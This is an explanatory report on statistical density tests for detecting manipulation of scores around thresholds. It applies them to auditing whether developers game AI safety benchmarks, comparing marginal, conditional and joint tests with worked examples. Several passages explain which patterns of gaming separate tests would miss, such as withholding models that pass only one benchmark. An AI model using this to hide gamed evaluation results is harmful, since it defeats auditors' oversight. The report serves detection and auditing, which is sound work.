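# Marginal and joint manipulation tests for AI safety evaluations with several thresholds

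## How a density test detects manipulation at one threshold

A density test, which economists also call a manipulation test, checks statistically for gaming around a threshold. When a reward depends on reaching a certain score, people who can adjust the score tend to push it over the threshold, leaving too many scores just above and too few just below. The test compares the density of scores on the two sides. Economists have used it on vote counts, earnings and official population figures, usually to find out whether they can trust a study that relies on the threshold.

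The same problem is harder in safety evaluations of AI models. Suppose a developer may release a model only if it passes several safety benchmarks, each a fixed set of test items with a pass mark. An auditor or other outsider has the scores of many models and wants to know whether their developers passed the benchmarks honestly. The scores on each benchmark might look normal even if suspiciously many models pass every benchmark. Whether a density test could reveal this depends on what the test measures at a single threshold.

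### A scholarship with a pass mark

Suppose a scholarship goes to every student who gets at least 70 percent in an exam. The exam result is the *score*, which econometricians call the running variable. The *threshold* is 70, the lowest passing result. For convenience, we subtract 70 from every result, which puts the threshold at 0 and gives a student with 72 percent a score of 2. If a benchmark counts harmful answers, we must also flip the sign so that a higher score means safer.

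The *density* of the scores describes how concentrated they are around each value. A histogram with narrow bars gives a rough picture of it. If f is the density, the chance that a score falls in a short interval of width d around x is about f(x) × d. A *density jump* is a difference between the density just above the threshold and just below it.

Thresholds of this kind interest researchers because they produce something close to an experiment. In 1960 the psychologists Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell compared students who had narrowly won a merit award with students who had narrowly missed it, and attributed the difference in their later academic results to the award. This method is called the *regression discontinuity design*. Lee and Lemieux report in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics* that economists paid it little attention until the late 1990s, when they began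 to apply it to financial aid, class sizes and many other subjects. The comparison works only if the students just above and just below the threshold are otherwise alike, and manipulation can make them differ.

How much influence can people have over their scores before that happens? A good deal, as Lee (2005), in *Randomized Experiments from Non-random Selection in U.S. House Elections*, showed. In Lee's model each student has a type w, which stands for everything about her, including ability and effort. Given her type, her score is a random draw from a distribution with density f(v | w). The types may differ in any way: one student's results may centre on 85 percent and another's on 60. Lee requires only that each student have some chance of passing and some chance of failing, and that each student's own density be continuous at the threshold. The density for the whole class is the average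 of the individual densities,

f(v) = ∫ f(v | w) dG(w),

where G is the distribution of types, and under mild conditions an average of continuous densities is itself continuous.

A student can study harder and shift her whole range of likely scores upward, but whether she gets 69.9 or 70.1 is luck. If she can choose between them, say because a friendly teacher will add the missing fraction of a mark, the density of her own likely scores jumps at 70. If enough students can do this, the density of the class's scores jumps there too. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, introduced the terms partial manipulation for the first situation, where chance still affects the score, and complete manipulation for the second, where the person controls it entirely.

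A jump suggests either exact control or selection of the results that enter the data. For example, if students may resit until they pass and the school keeps only the last result, most near misses disappear from the record, even though nobody controlled any single result. Marks can also be heavily influenced without exact control, and this may produce no jump. A school that spends the whole year teaching to the exam raises everyone's marks and leaves no jump at 70.

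### Three tests for a jump

McCrary's test, the oldest of the three, starts from a histogram with very narrow bars, drawn so that no bar straddles the threshold. The second step fits straight lines through the tops of the nearby bars, once with only the bars above the threshold and once with only the bars below. The fit gives most weight to the bars nearest the threshold and none to bars further away than a distance h, the bandwidth. The height at which each line meets the threshold is the estimate of the density on that side: f₊ above and f₋ below. The quantity of interest is

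θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋,

so θ = 0 means no jump, and θ = 0.405 means that the density just above is 1.5 times the density just below. With n scores in all, the standard error of θ is the square root of (24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋) / (nh). Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a number to compare with the normal distribution, and a value beyond ±1.96 rejects continuity at the 5 percent level.

The width of the bars makes little difference as long as the bandwidth is more than about ten times as large. The bandwidth matters a great deal because a wide one brings in more data but lets the distribution's curvature far from the threshold distort the estimate at the threshold. McCrary advises choosing the bandwidth by eye, with an automatic rule as a guide, and making it smaller for testing than the value that would give the most accurate estimate.

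The method of Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Manipulation testing based on density discontinuity*, does away with the histogram and the choice of bar width. It works on the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives for each value x the share of scores at or below x. Density is the slope of that curve, so a density jump appears as a kink at the threshold. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the cumulative distribution from all the scores.
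2. Fit a low-order polynomial to the curve on each side of the threshold, giving more weight to nearby scores.
3. Take the slope of each polynomial at the threshold as the density on that side.
4. Divide the difference between the two slopes by its standard error and compare the result with the normal distribution.

A restricted version of the test allows the two polynomials to differ only in their slopes at the threshold. For polynomials of order p, this reduces the number of coefficients to estimate from 2p + 2 to p + 2. If the restriction is true, the test is better at detecting a jump.

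The third test needs no curve fitting. In *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics*, Bugni and Canay (2018) take the q scores closest to the threshold, on either side, and count the number S that are at or above it. If the density is continuous, each of these scores is about as likely to lie above the threshold as below it, so S behaves like the number of heads in q tosses of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is twice the smaller of the probabilities of getting at most S heads and at most q − S heads.

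The test can be done by hand. Suppose the six scores nearest the threshold are all passes. If each score were equally likely to be a pass or a fail, the chance of six passes would be 1/64. Doubling it to allow for six fails gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, which is low enough to reject that assumption at the 5 percent level. With only five scores, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, even if all five are passes, so five scores can never reject at that level. The 1 percent level requires at least eight scores.

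A test with only the minimum of six scores will rarely detect a jump. When there is a jump, the share of nearby scores that lie above the threshold tends towards f₊ / (f₊ + f₋). If the density is 1.5 times as high just above the threshold as just below it, that share is 0.6. Six scores would then all land on one side with probability 0.6⁶ + 0.4⁶, about 5 percent, compared with 3 percent if there were no jump. By the standard formula for a test of proportions, detecting a jump of that size four times out of five requires nearly 200 scores close to the threshold.

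Using more scores means including some further from the threshold, where the density may differ for reasons other than manipulation. Bugni and Canay's rule for choosing q therefore gives a smaller q when the density at the threshold is steep or low. In Lee's data on 6,559 US House elections, the rule selected the 138 closest races. Democrats won 73 of them, which gives a p-value of 0.55.

### Elections and roll calls

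McCrary tried the histogram test in one setting where manipulation seemed implausible and another where it seemed almost certain. The implausible case was elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, since voters can hardly coordinate to produce a margin of a few votes. The score is the Democratic candidate's margin over the strongest rival, and the threshold is zero. Across 16,917 elections, the estimate of θ was −0.060 with a standard error of 0.108, so chance could easily explain its difference from zero.

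The other setting was roll-call voting inside the House, with 35,052 votes from 1857 to 2004. The score is the share of members in favour, and the threshold is one half. Members vote in public, deal with one another for years and can trade support across bills. The estimate was 0.521 with a standard error of 0.079, which means the density just above one half was about 1.7 times the density just below. The difference is larger in the raw histogram, where bills passed by one or two votes 2.6 times as often as they failed by one or two.

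Leaders can produce that jump without anyone miscounting votes. If they know roughly how members will vote, they can bring a bill to the floor when they expect a narrow win and hold it back when they expect a narrow defeat. Similarly, a developer may be able to run a benchmark privately before deciding which model to submit, which makes roll calls a closer parallel than elections.

### Scores that come in steps

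All three tests assume a score that can take any value near the threshold. A benchmark of N items, each marked right or wrong, has only N + 1 possible scores. With 100 items and a pass mark of 90, no score falls between 89 and 90, so a difference between the counts at those two scores may come from the general slope of the distribution.

The difficulty is clearest in the sign test. Suppose a dozen models score exactly 90, which is the threshold and counts as a pass. The six scores nearest the threshold are then all passes, so the test rejects even though nobody has manipulated anything. Placing the threshold at 89.5 fixes this, but comparing the number of 90s with the number of 89s still can't separate a slope in the density from a jump at the threshold.

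The problem has arisen with population figures, which are whole numbers. Eggers et al. (2017) found conclusive evidence of manipulation in official population numbers in France, Italy and Germany, and showed that the standard tests are biased when the score is discrete.

Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, designed a test for this situation. It uses the number of cases exactly at the threshold. If the probabilities of neighbouring scores change smoothly enough, that number has a known distribution, given the counts around it. In the simplest case, with a threshold of 90, the probabilities of 89, 90 and 91 lie on a straight line. The probability of 90 is then exactly a third of the total for the three scores, so if 30 models have these scores, about 10 should be at 90, and 18 would be very unlikely. The test depends on the smoothness assumption, because a distribution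 with a natural peak at 90 would show the same excess.

Frandsen reports that the test, applied to vote counts in American union elections, revealed manipulation in close contests. The manipulation favoured employers when Republicans controlled the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency responsible for the elections, and unions otherwise. Pooling all the years might have hidden much of this manipulation, because the two biases would have partly offset each other.

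### What a result can prove

A significant jump is evidence that the densities differ at the threshold, but it doesn't show why. McCrary gives the example of teachers who award bonus points to a random subset of the students who just failed. The density jumps, but the students on the two sides remain comparable, so a study of the threshold would still give the right answer.

A more serious weakness is that the test can miss manipulation when upward and downward moves offset each other. In another of McCrary's examples, teachers decide which students must attend summer school. They lower the scores of some students who had just passed, because the course would help them, and raise the scores of an equal number who had just failed, because the course would harm them. The density stays continuous despite the extensive manipulation. The test is informative only when people move scores mainly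 in one direction. Ishihara and Sawada (2020), in *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs*, have since derived an explicit assumption under which a density test can detect the manipulation that would invalidate a causal estimate.

House elections may be a real case of such cancelling. Caughey and Sekhon found that bare winners and bare losers between 1942 and 2008 differed markedly in characteristics fixed before the vote. They also noted that the incumbent party won three-quarters of the close races, a figure reported in Hartman (2020), *Equivalence Testing for Regression Discontinuity Designs*. McCrary's score, the Democratic margin, is badly suited to detecting this pattern. A Democratic incumbent who turns a narrow loss into a narrow win moves a race from just below the threshold to just above it, and a Republican incumbent who does the same moves one the other way, so the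 shifts largely cancel in the total. The smooth density in McCrary's data is therefore weaker evidence against manipulation than it first appears.

Even without offsetting moves, a test may miss a real jump. Bugni and Canay ran all three tests on simulated data at the 10 percent level, at which a sound test rejects in about 10 percent of data sets without a jump. They started from a bell curve centred on the threshold, 0, with a standard deviation of 1. To create a jump, they moved some of the scores between 0 and 0.1 to the other side. The chance of a move was 20 percent right at the threshold and fell to zero at 0.1. This makes the density just on one side of the threshold 1.5 times the density just on the other, though it moves only about four scores in every thousand.

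They also tried a density that has no jump but falls by two-thirds over a short stretch around the threshold. The table gives the percentage of data sets in which each test rejected continuity.

| Simulated data | Sign test | Histogram test | Cumulative-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, no jump, 1,000 scores | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Bell curve with jump, 1,000 scores | 25.2 | 17.0 | 11.4 |
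| Bell curve with jump, 5,000 scores | 63.7 | 50.0 | 33.2 |
| Steep slope, no jump, 1,000 scores | 35.9 | 84.9 | 59.9 |
| Steep slope, no jump, 5,000 scores | 36.7 | 99.7 | 93.5 |

With 1,000 scores, the best test missed the jump about three times in four, and the cumulative-distribution test detected it barely more often than it raised false alarms. No test was best in every case. With 1,000 scores from a skewed distribution, the histogram test detected 26.4 percent of the jumps and the sign test 19.5 percent.

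The steep slope caused false alarms. The sign test raised the fewest because it used only scores close to the threshold, about 39 out of 1,000, while the other two tests used around 400. More data made the other two tests' false alarms more frequent. There is no complete remedy, because for any given number of scores, some smooth curve is steep enough to look like a jump. Anyone who applies these tests to benchmark results has to argue separately that the distribution should be fairly flat near the threshold.

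### Showing that a jump is small

Researchers usually run density tests hoping to find no significant jump, and when they find none, they conclude that nobody manipulated the scores. That conclusion doesn't follow, and researchers with fewer scores are more likely to reach it, because a jump is harder to detect in a small sample.

Equivalence testing reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that a substantial jump exists and rejecting that assumption only if the data rule it out. In the version in *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2024), the researcher first chooses the largest density ratio that would still count as negligible, for example 1.5, and then computes an interval extending 1.645 standard errors on either side of McCrary's estimate of θ. If the whole interval lies between −0.405 and 0.405, the logarithms of 2/3 and 1.5, the jump is negligible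 at the 5 percent level; otherwise the test is inconclusive.

McCrary's figures for House elections pass this test. The interval for θ runs from −0.238 to 0.118, so the density ratio lies between about 0.79 and 1.12. Even if the estimate of θ were exactly zero, the standard error must be below 0.247 to pass. By the standard-error formula, that requires at least about 160 scores on each side of the threshold within one bandwidth.

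Hartman's earlier equivalence test, which uses the density estimates of Cattaneo and colleagues, had the same range of 2/3 to 1.5. Regulators comparing generic with brand-name drugs commonly use a stricter range of 4/5 to 5/4, but Hartman chose the wider one because density estimates are imprecise. In her simulations, the conventional tests rarely detected manipulation in small samples, and her own test also had limited power. When she re-examined close elections from several countries, the pooled data showed no strong evidence of manipulation. A 50 percent jump remained possible in some individual countries and periods, though the original analysis had found nothing significant in any of them.

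Fitzgerald applied the check to data from 36 political science articles, running 45 density tests. The median data set had 1,450 observations. In 44.4 percent of the tests, the data could not rule out a 50 percent upward jump. That share falls below 5 percent only if a jump of 350.9 percent counts as negligible. A later version, *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design* (Fitzgerald, 2025), has the same main results and adds bootstrap methods for clustered observations.

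An imprecise estimate fails the equivalence test just as a large jump does, so these failures are not evidence of widespread cheating. Conventional tests give mixed results. *Joint diagnostic test of regression discontinuity designs* (Fusejima, Ishihara and Sawada, 2023) collected 23 density tests from leading economics journals, of which one (4.35 percent) rejected continuity at the 5 percent level, about what chance would give. On Fitzgerald's data, McCrary's test rejected in 37.8 percent of cases and the test by Cattaneo and colleagues in 11 to 16 percent. Selective reporting may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results, as Fitzgerald suspects. But the two tests also disagree widely on the same data, and Bugni and Canay's simulations suggest that some rejections by McCrary's histogram-based test come from steep or sharply curved densities.

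### Two scores and one boundary

Now suppose a model must pass two benchmarks, A and B. Each model is a point on a plane, with its score on A on the horizontal axis, its score on B on the vertical axis, and both thresholds at 0. The *passing region* is the set of score combinations that meet every threshold, which here is the upper right quarter of the plane. The *joint boundary* is the edge of this region. It is L-shaped, with one arm running up from the corner, where A is exactly at its threshold and B passes, and the other running right, where B is exactly at its threshold and A passes. With more benchmarks, the joint boundary has one face for each benchmark, where that benchmark's score is at its threshold and all the others pass.

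Three densities describe such data:

- The *joint density* f(a, b) describes how thickly the models lie around each pair of scores.
- The *marginal density* of A is the density of the A scores whatever the B scores are. It is the integral of f(a, b) over all values of b.
- The *conditional density* of A is the density of the A scores among models that pass B. It is the integral of f(a, b) over b ≥ 0 only, divided by the share of models that pass B.

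Suppose 60 models score within a point of the threshold on A, and 40 of them pass B. A test on the marginal density of A uses all 60, and a test on the conditional density of A among models that pass B uses the 40. The result on A determines whether a model passes overall only for those 40, because the other 20 fail whatever they score on A.

Rules with several benchmarks either declare a model safe only if every score passes or require the developer to add safeguards if any score fails. If all scores are signed so that higher means safer, both rules have the same joint boundary, because a model triggers the safeguards exactly when it lies outside the passing region. A test for a jump in density across that boundary therefore applies to either rule.

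## What separate tests on each benchmark can and cannot see

An auditor with scores on several benchmarks can run a density test on each one. Each of these *separate tests* uses a marginal density, which pools models that pass the other benchmarks with models that fail them. Manipulation aimed at passing every benchmark may affect only some of the pooled models, and the rest can mask it.

### Three null hypotheses

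A density test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that stands unless the data contradict it. With several benchmarks, there are three candidates:

- *Marginal null:* the marginal density of each score is continuous at its threshold.
- *Conditional null:* the density of each score among the models that pass all the other benchmarks is continuous at its threshold.
- *Joint null:* the joint density is continuous at every point of the joint boundary.

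An extension of Lee's averaging argument for a single score implies that honest scores should satisfy the joint null. *Manipulation Testing in Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Bugni, Crippa and Restrepo, 2026) assumes that each type of person has a joint density of scores that is continuous at the joint boundary. Under a mild condition, the average of these densities over all types is then continuous there too.

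*Manipulation Test for Multidimensional RDD* (Crippa, 2025) proves that the joint null implies the conditional null. With two benchmarks, the conditional density of A comes from integrating f(a, b) over the passing values of b. If f(a, b) has no jump at a = 0 for any of those values, the integral has none either. The converse fails because jumps in opposite directions at different values of b can cancel in the integral.

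Crippa nevertheless prefers to test the conditional null, which is simple to interpret because it rules out changing the overall result by manipulating a single score. The joint null concerns infinitely many boundary points, so a test of it could have low power.

The marginal null stands apart from the other two. It doesn't imply the conditional null or follow from it, and it doesn't follow from the joint null either. To see why, let J(b) be the jump in the joint density at A's threshold for models that score b on B:

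J(b) = f(0⁺, b) − f(0⁻, b),

where 0⁺ and 0⁻ mean just above and just below the threshold. The jump in the marginal density of A is the integral of J(b) over all values of b. If p is the share of models that pass B, splitting that integral at B's threshold gives

marginal jump = p × (jump among models that pass B) + (1 − p) × (jump among models that fail B).

With more than two benchmarks, "pass B" becomes "pass all the others" and "fail B" becomes "fail at least one other". The joint boundary includes A's threshold only where a model passes all the other benchmarks, so the second term does not affect joint passing. A separate test on A still measures the sum of both terms.

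The numerical examples in the next three subsections are original to this report. In the two examples that specify a joint density, both scores range from −1 to 1 and both thresholds are 0. If the scores were independent and uniform, their joint density would be 1/4 everywhere in this range, and 25 percent of the models would pass both benchmarks.

### A hidden jump

Suppose that the joint density is instead

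f(a, b) = (1/4)(1 + d × sign(a) × sign(b)), with d = 0.4,

where the sign is +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. The density is 0.35 wherever a model passes both benchmarks or fails both, and 0.15 wherever it passes exactly one. Half of the models still pass A and half still pass B, but 35 percent now pass both.

A typical group of 100 models close to A's threshold would look like this:

| Score on A | Pass B | Fail B | Total |
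|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Just below the threshold | 15 | 35 | 50 |

A separate test on A compares the two totals, which are equal. More data won't help, because the marginal null is true, with each score's marginal density exactly 1/2 across the whole range. But among the models that pass B, the density is 2.33 times as high just above A's threshold as just below it. A sign test on those models alone would detect the jump four times out of five with about 47 of them close to the threshold.

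In McCrary's summer-school example, upward and downward moves cancelled at a single threshold, and the scores gave no way to tell them apart. Here we can tell them apart by the result on B, because models that pass B show an excess above A's threshold and models that fail B show an excess below it.

The table also shows a suspicious jump in the pass rate on B, from 30 percent of the models just below A's threshold to 70 percent just above it. If skill on A and skill on B go together, the pass rate on B should rise gradually with the score on A, not by 40 percentage points over a tiny difference in that score.

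Manipulation is completely hidden from the separate tests only if the pass rates on A and B stay fixed. Each additional model that passes both then requires an additional model that fails both, which is why the share failing both has also risen from 25 to 35 percent. Developers who only push scores upward would raise the separate pass rates too. They could produce the hidden pattern more easily by reporting fewer of the models that pass only one benchmark.

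The pass rates also limit how large the excess can be. If 90 percent of models pass each of two benchmarks, independent scores would give a joint pass rate of 81 percent. Manipulation that keeps the separate rates fixed cannot raise the joint rate above 90 percent, so the excess is at most 9 percentage points. With ten such benchmarks, independent scores would give a joint rate of about 35 percent, and the excess could reach 55 points.

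Checking the benchmarks in pairs isn't enough either. For example, three scores a, b and c can have the joint density (1/8)(1 + 0.4 × sign(a) × sign(b) × sign(c)). Any two of the scores are then exactly independent and evenly spread, so neither the separate densities nor the joint density of any pair has a jump. But 17.5 percent of models pass all three benchmarks, compared with 12.5 percent if all three scores were independent. Among models that pass any two of the benchmarks, the density of the remaining score jumps by the same factor of 2.33.

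### A diluted jump

Exact cancelling is a special case. More often, the score distribution of models that fail on other benchmarks will have no jump, and including these models will make a real jump among the rest harder to detect.

Suppose developers push a score over its threshold only when the model passes every other benchmark, because otherwise the push wouldn't change the overall result. Of 400 models close to benchmark A's threshold, 100 pass all the other benchmarks. Because of the pushing, 60 of those 100 are above the threshold and 40 are below. The other 300 split evenly, with 150 on each side.

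If there were no jump, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation equal to the square root of the number of models. The t-statistic is the observed difference divided by this standard deviation, and it must exceed 1.96 to be significant at the 5 percent level. A test on the 100 models that pass everything else has a t-statistic of 20/√100 = 2.0. A separate test includes 300 more models, which add noise but no signal, so it compares 210 models with 190 and has a t-statistic of 20/√400 = 1.0.

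In general, if a share p of the models near the threshold pass all the other benchmarks, the separate test's t-statistic is √p times that of the conditional test. This also holds approximately for the tests that fit curves if both use the same bandwidth, because their standard errors also shrink with the square root of the number of nearby scores. To match the conditional test, the separate test needs 1/p times as many models.

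The loss grows quickly with the number of benchmarks. The table assumes that models pass each of the other benchmarks independently with probability 0.8, and that the conditional test has a t-statistic of 3.

| Benchmarks in total | Share passing all the others | t-statistic of the separate test | Models needed to match the conditional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 2.7 | 1.25 times as many |
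| 5 | 41% | 1.9 | 2.4 times as many |
| 10 | 13% | 1.1 | 7.5 times as many |
| 20 | 1.4% | 0.4 | 69 times as many |

If the scores tend to rise and fall together, more models pass all the other benchmarks and the loss is smaller. A conditional test also needs enough data, and with 20 independent benchmarks it could use only the 1.4 percent of models that pass the other 19.

The separate test is more powerful if developers push scores on A regardless of the result on B. If all 400 models in the example split 60 to 40, the separate test compares 240 with 160 and has a t-statistic of 4.0, while the conditional test's is still 2.0. The marginal density is therefore better for detecting indiscriminate gaming of one benchmark, and the conditional density for detecting manipulation aimed at the overall result.

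### More joint passes without a jump

Now suppose that the joint density is

f(a, b) = (1/4)(1 + a × b).

Each marginal density is again 1/2 everywhere, and half of the models pass each benchmark. The share that passes both is (1/4)(1 + 1/4), or 31.25 percent, compared with 25 percent if the scores were independent. But the joint density has no jump anywhere. It equals 1/4 at every point of the joint boundary and changes smoothly on both sides.

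| | Independent scores | Hidden jump | Smooth excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 25% | 35% | 31.25% |
| Pass only A | 25% | 15% | 18.75% |
| Pass only B | 25% | 15% | 18.75% |
| Fail both | 25% | 35% | 31.25% |
| Correlation between the scores | 0 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Density ratio across the joint boundary | 1 | 2.33 | 1 |

Only the last row distinguishes a hidden jump from a smooth excess. The pass rates and the correlation are similar in both cases.

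In the smooth example, the pass rate on B rises steadily from 25 percent for the lowest scores on A to 75 percent for the highest, and is 50 percent on both sides of A's threshold. All three null hypotheses are true, so any density test, whether separate, conditional or joint, will reject only at its false positive rate. A test that used too wide a band could reject simply because the density slopes upward. Among models that pass B, 1.29 times as many score within 0.5 above A's threshold as within 0.5 below it.

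A smooth excess often has an innocent cause, such as a *common factor*, a general ability or trait that moves many benchmark scores together and so raises the joint pass rate. Two normally distributed scores centred on their thresholds, with a correlation of 0.59, have a joint pass rate of 35 percent, the same as in the hidden example. But developers could also create a smooth excess deliberately, by improving all the scores together without making the models safer. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence of what the joint pass rate would be without manipulation, which the densities near the thresholds don't provide.

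### Jumps that cancel along the boundary

A conditional test can also miss jumps in the joint density, because they can cancel out among the models that pass everything else. Bugni and colleagues' paper contains an example in which the joint density jumps at almost every boundary point but the density of the score is smooth.

The example has two scores, z₁ and z₂, but only z₁ has a threshold, at 0. The joint density is

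f(z₁, z₂) = φ(z₁) φ(z₂) for z₁ ≥ 0, and
f(z₁, z₂) = φ(z₁) φ(z₂) [1 + z₂ / (2(1 + z₂²))] for z₁ < 0,

where φ is the standard normal density, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The factor in square brackets is 1.25 at z₂ = 1 and 0.75 at z₂ = −1. Where z₂ is 1, then, the density just below the threshold is a quarter higher than the density just above it, and where z₂ is −1 it is a quarter lower. The two sides agree only at z₂ = 0.

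Each positive value of z₂ has a corresponding negative value with an equal and opposite adjustment, and the normal density weights the two equally. The adjustments therefore cancel when we integrate over z₂, so the marginal density of z₁ is exactly φ(z₁). No test on z₁ alone can detect the jumps, however large the sample.

Bugni and colleagues present this as a weakness of tests based on *signed distance*, which is how far a case lies from the joint boundary, positive inside the passing region and negative outside. With a single threshold, the signed distance is just z₁, so the example applies equally to a separate test. It also applies to a conditional test, because with no other benchmark to pass, the conditional density is the same as the marginal one. If z₂ did have a threshold at 0, there would be a jump for a conditional test to detect, because among the cases that pass that threshold,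 the density of z₁ is about 18 percent higher just below z₁'s threshold than just above it.

In *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Samiahulin (2026) shows that, with several thresholds, the jump in the density of the signed distance is the integral of the joint density's jumps along the joint boundary. The formula is much like the one for the marginal density, but it leaves out models that fail another benchmark, so the jump in the hidden example would appear in full. Jumps in opposite directions on different stretches of the boundary still cancel.

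### Jumps that have no effect on joint passing

Separate tests can also make the opposite error and detect a real jump that has nothing to do with passing every benchmark. On the same square of scores from −1 to 1, suppose that the joint density is 0.25 wherever a model passes B. Where a model fails B with a score of b, the joint density is 0.25 + 0.2|b| above A's threshold and 0.25 − 0.2|b| below it. Integrating over b gives A a marginal density of 0.60 above the threshold (0.35 from models that fail B and 0.25 from models that pass it) and 0.40 below (0.15 and 0.25), a ratio of 1.5. With enough data, a separate test on A will reject. But 25 percent of the models pass both benchmarks, as they would without the jump. The joint density is also continuous along the whole joint boundary, because 0.2|b| shrinks to zero as b approaches B's threshold.

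Such a jump could arise if developers whose models fail B still want to advertise a pass on A. It may be worth investigating as manipulation of A, but it isn't evidence that anyone manipulated the overall result.

Executives also have several thresholds to aim at when they report company earnings. *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds* (Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1999) compared quarterly earnings from 1974 to 1996 with three targets: a positive profit, the result for the same period a year earlier, and the analysts' forecast. It found that executives managed earnings to exceed each target, and that a positive profit mattered most. An executive whose company is bound to report a loss may still gain by matching the forecast, so an excess of companies that just match it doesn't show how many executives managed earnings to meet all three targets. Degeorge and colleagues studied conditional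 as well as unconditional distributions, and the hierarchy among the targets.

### False alarms from many tests

Even when every marginal density is continuous, an auditor who runs many separate tests will probably find a jump somewhere. If the tests are independent and each runs at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm in k tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 9.75 percent for two benchmarks, 23 percent for five and 40 percent for ten.

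Treating the tests as approximately independent is reasonable, even when the scores are correlated. Crippa proves that the test statistics for the different conditional densities become independent as the sample grows. Each test relies on models close to one threshold, and few models are close to two thresholds at once.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With two benchmarks, the auditor runs each test at the 2.5 percent level and rejects if either is significant. The overall false-alarm rate is then 1 − 0.975², or 4.9375 percent, only slightly below the 5 percent allowed. Crippa's simulations applied the correction to the conditional densities of two to four scores, and the corrected tests rejected a true null hypothesis in 1.9 to 4.1 percent of samples. These rates were lower than the theoretical ones, mostly where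 there were few observations.

The correction makes real jumps harder to detect. With ten benchmarks, each separate test must reach a t-statistic of 2.81 instead of 1.96, which compounds the effect of dilution. Suppose a conditional test has a t-statistic of 4 and a quarter of the models near the threshold pass all the other benchmarks. The separate test then has a t-statistic of 2, which is significant on its own but not after the correction. Bugni and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as the number of scores increases, which is one reason to combine the evidence in a single joint test.

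Correcting the significance level also does not change which densities are tested. Tests on the marginal densities would still miss the hidden jump completely, and with enough data they would still reject when the only jump is among models that fail another benchmark.

### What researchers do in practice

Separate tests are nonetheless the most common check in studies with several thresholds. Crippa reviewed eleven published studies in which people, schools, companies or municipalities had to meet every threshold to qualify for a treatment. Seven used separate tests, three used a test on the distance from the boundary, and one reported no test. Three of the seven tested the conditional densities, keeping only the cases that met the other thresholds. Crippa found no theoretical justification for the chosen procedure in any of the eleven studies.

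A larger survey by Bugni and colleagues, which includes all eleven of those studies, has similar results. Of 24 studies with several scores, 13 used separate tests, six used signed distance and five reported no test. The survey doesn't distinguish separate tests on marginal densities from tests on conditional ones, so we can't tell from it how many of the 13 would have missed a hidden jump.

Separate tests make little sense for studies of geographic borders, where the two scores are latitude and longitude, because an irregular border has no fixed threshold for either coordinate. Most of these studies reported no density test, and the ten that reported one all used signed distance.

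Researchers use signed distance much more often to estimate effects than to detect manipulation. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Titiunik and Yu, 2026) reviewed 82 studies, most of them geographic, and found that 76 pooled all cases near the boundary by their distance from it. Only five reported separate effects for different points or stretches of the boundary. Averaging this way can hide differences in the effect along the boundary, just as a signed-distance test can miss jumps that cancel out.

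## Tests designed for several thresholds at once

Four procedures can give an auditor one verdict on several benchmarks. The oldest reduces each model's scores to a single number, the signed distance from the joint boundary. Crippa published another in 2025, followed by Samiahulin in February 2026 and Bugni and colleagues in August 2026. All four test for a jump in density, but they combine the evidence from different parts of the boundary in different ways, which affects the kinds of manipulation they can detect.

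### Adding up the evidence from each benchmark

Crippa's test turns the conditional tests on the separate benchmarks into a single test:

1. Choose a benchmark and keep only the models that pass all the others.
2. Run the cumulative-distribution test of Cattaneo and colleagues on their scores. Divide the estimated density jump by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
3. Do the same for every other benchmark.
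4. Square the t-statistics and add them up.
5. Compare the sum with a chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom, where d is the number of benchmarks.

The chi-square distribution with d degrees of freedom describes the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. Without manipulation, the t-statistics are approximately independent and standard normal in a large sample, so the sum of their squares approximately follows this distribution. The test rejects at the 5 percent level when that sum exceeds 5.99 with two benchmarks, 11.07 with five and 18.31 with ten.

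If the t-statistics for two benchmarks are both 1.9, neither is significant on its own, but the sum of their squares is 7.22, so the chi-square test rejects. The Bonferroni test does not reject, because it requires at least one t-statistic above 2.24. If the t-statistics are instead 2.3 and 0.2, the sum of squares is 5.33, and the Bonferroni test rejects while the chi-square test does not.

The better choice between the chi-square and Bonferroni tests depends on how many benchmarks have a jump. Crippa compared the two tests for two, five and eight scores, assuming an equally large jump in every score, and the chi-square test was more powerful each time. For example, if each of five t-statistics has an expected value of 1.5, the chi-square test rejects about 74 percent of the time at the 5 percent level and the Bonferroni test about 53 percent.

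When only one score has a jump, the Bonferroni test is instead more powerful than the chi-square test, as Crippa showed in an appendix to the preprint. If one of the five t-statistics has an expected value of 3 and the others 0, the chi-square test rejects about 62 percent of the time and the Bonferroni test about 68 percent. A test on the largest t-statistic, with its exact critical value, is only slightly more powerful than Bonferroni, because with five scores the critical value falls only from 2.58 to 2.57.

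Crippa prefers the sum because people are likely to manipulate whichever score keeps them from qualifying, which spreads the jumps over all the scores. Developers could do the same. But if one benchmark is much easier to game than the rest, the largest t-statistic is the better choice.

In Crippa's simulations without jumps, which used 500 to 5,000 cases, the chi-square test was about as conservative as the Bonferroni test. It rejected the null hypothesis in 2.0 to 4.2 percent of samples at the 5 percent level.

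A more serious weakness is that the conditional tests themselves miss jumps that cancel along an edge. In one density that Samiahulin uses in simulations, the jumps cancel completely. Both scores range from −1 to 1. Among models that pass B with a score of b, the joint density is b/3 just above A's threshold and (1 − b)/3 just below it. The density is three times as high above the threshold as below it when b is 0.75, and the ratio is reversed when b is 0.25. Averaged over all passing values of b, the two sides are equal.

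The same happens along B's edge, so Crippa's test has nothing to detect, however large the sample. Exact cancelling is unlikely in real data, but partial cancelling also weakens the test.

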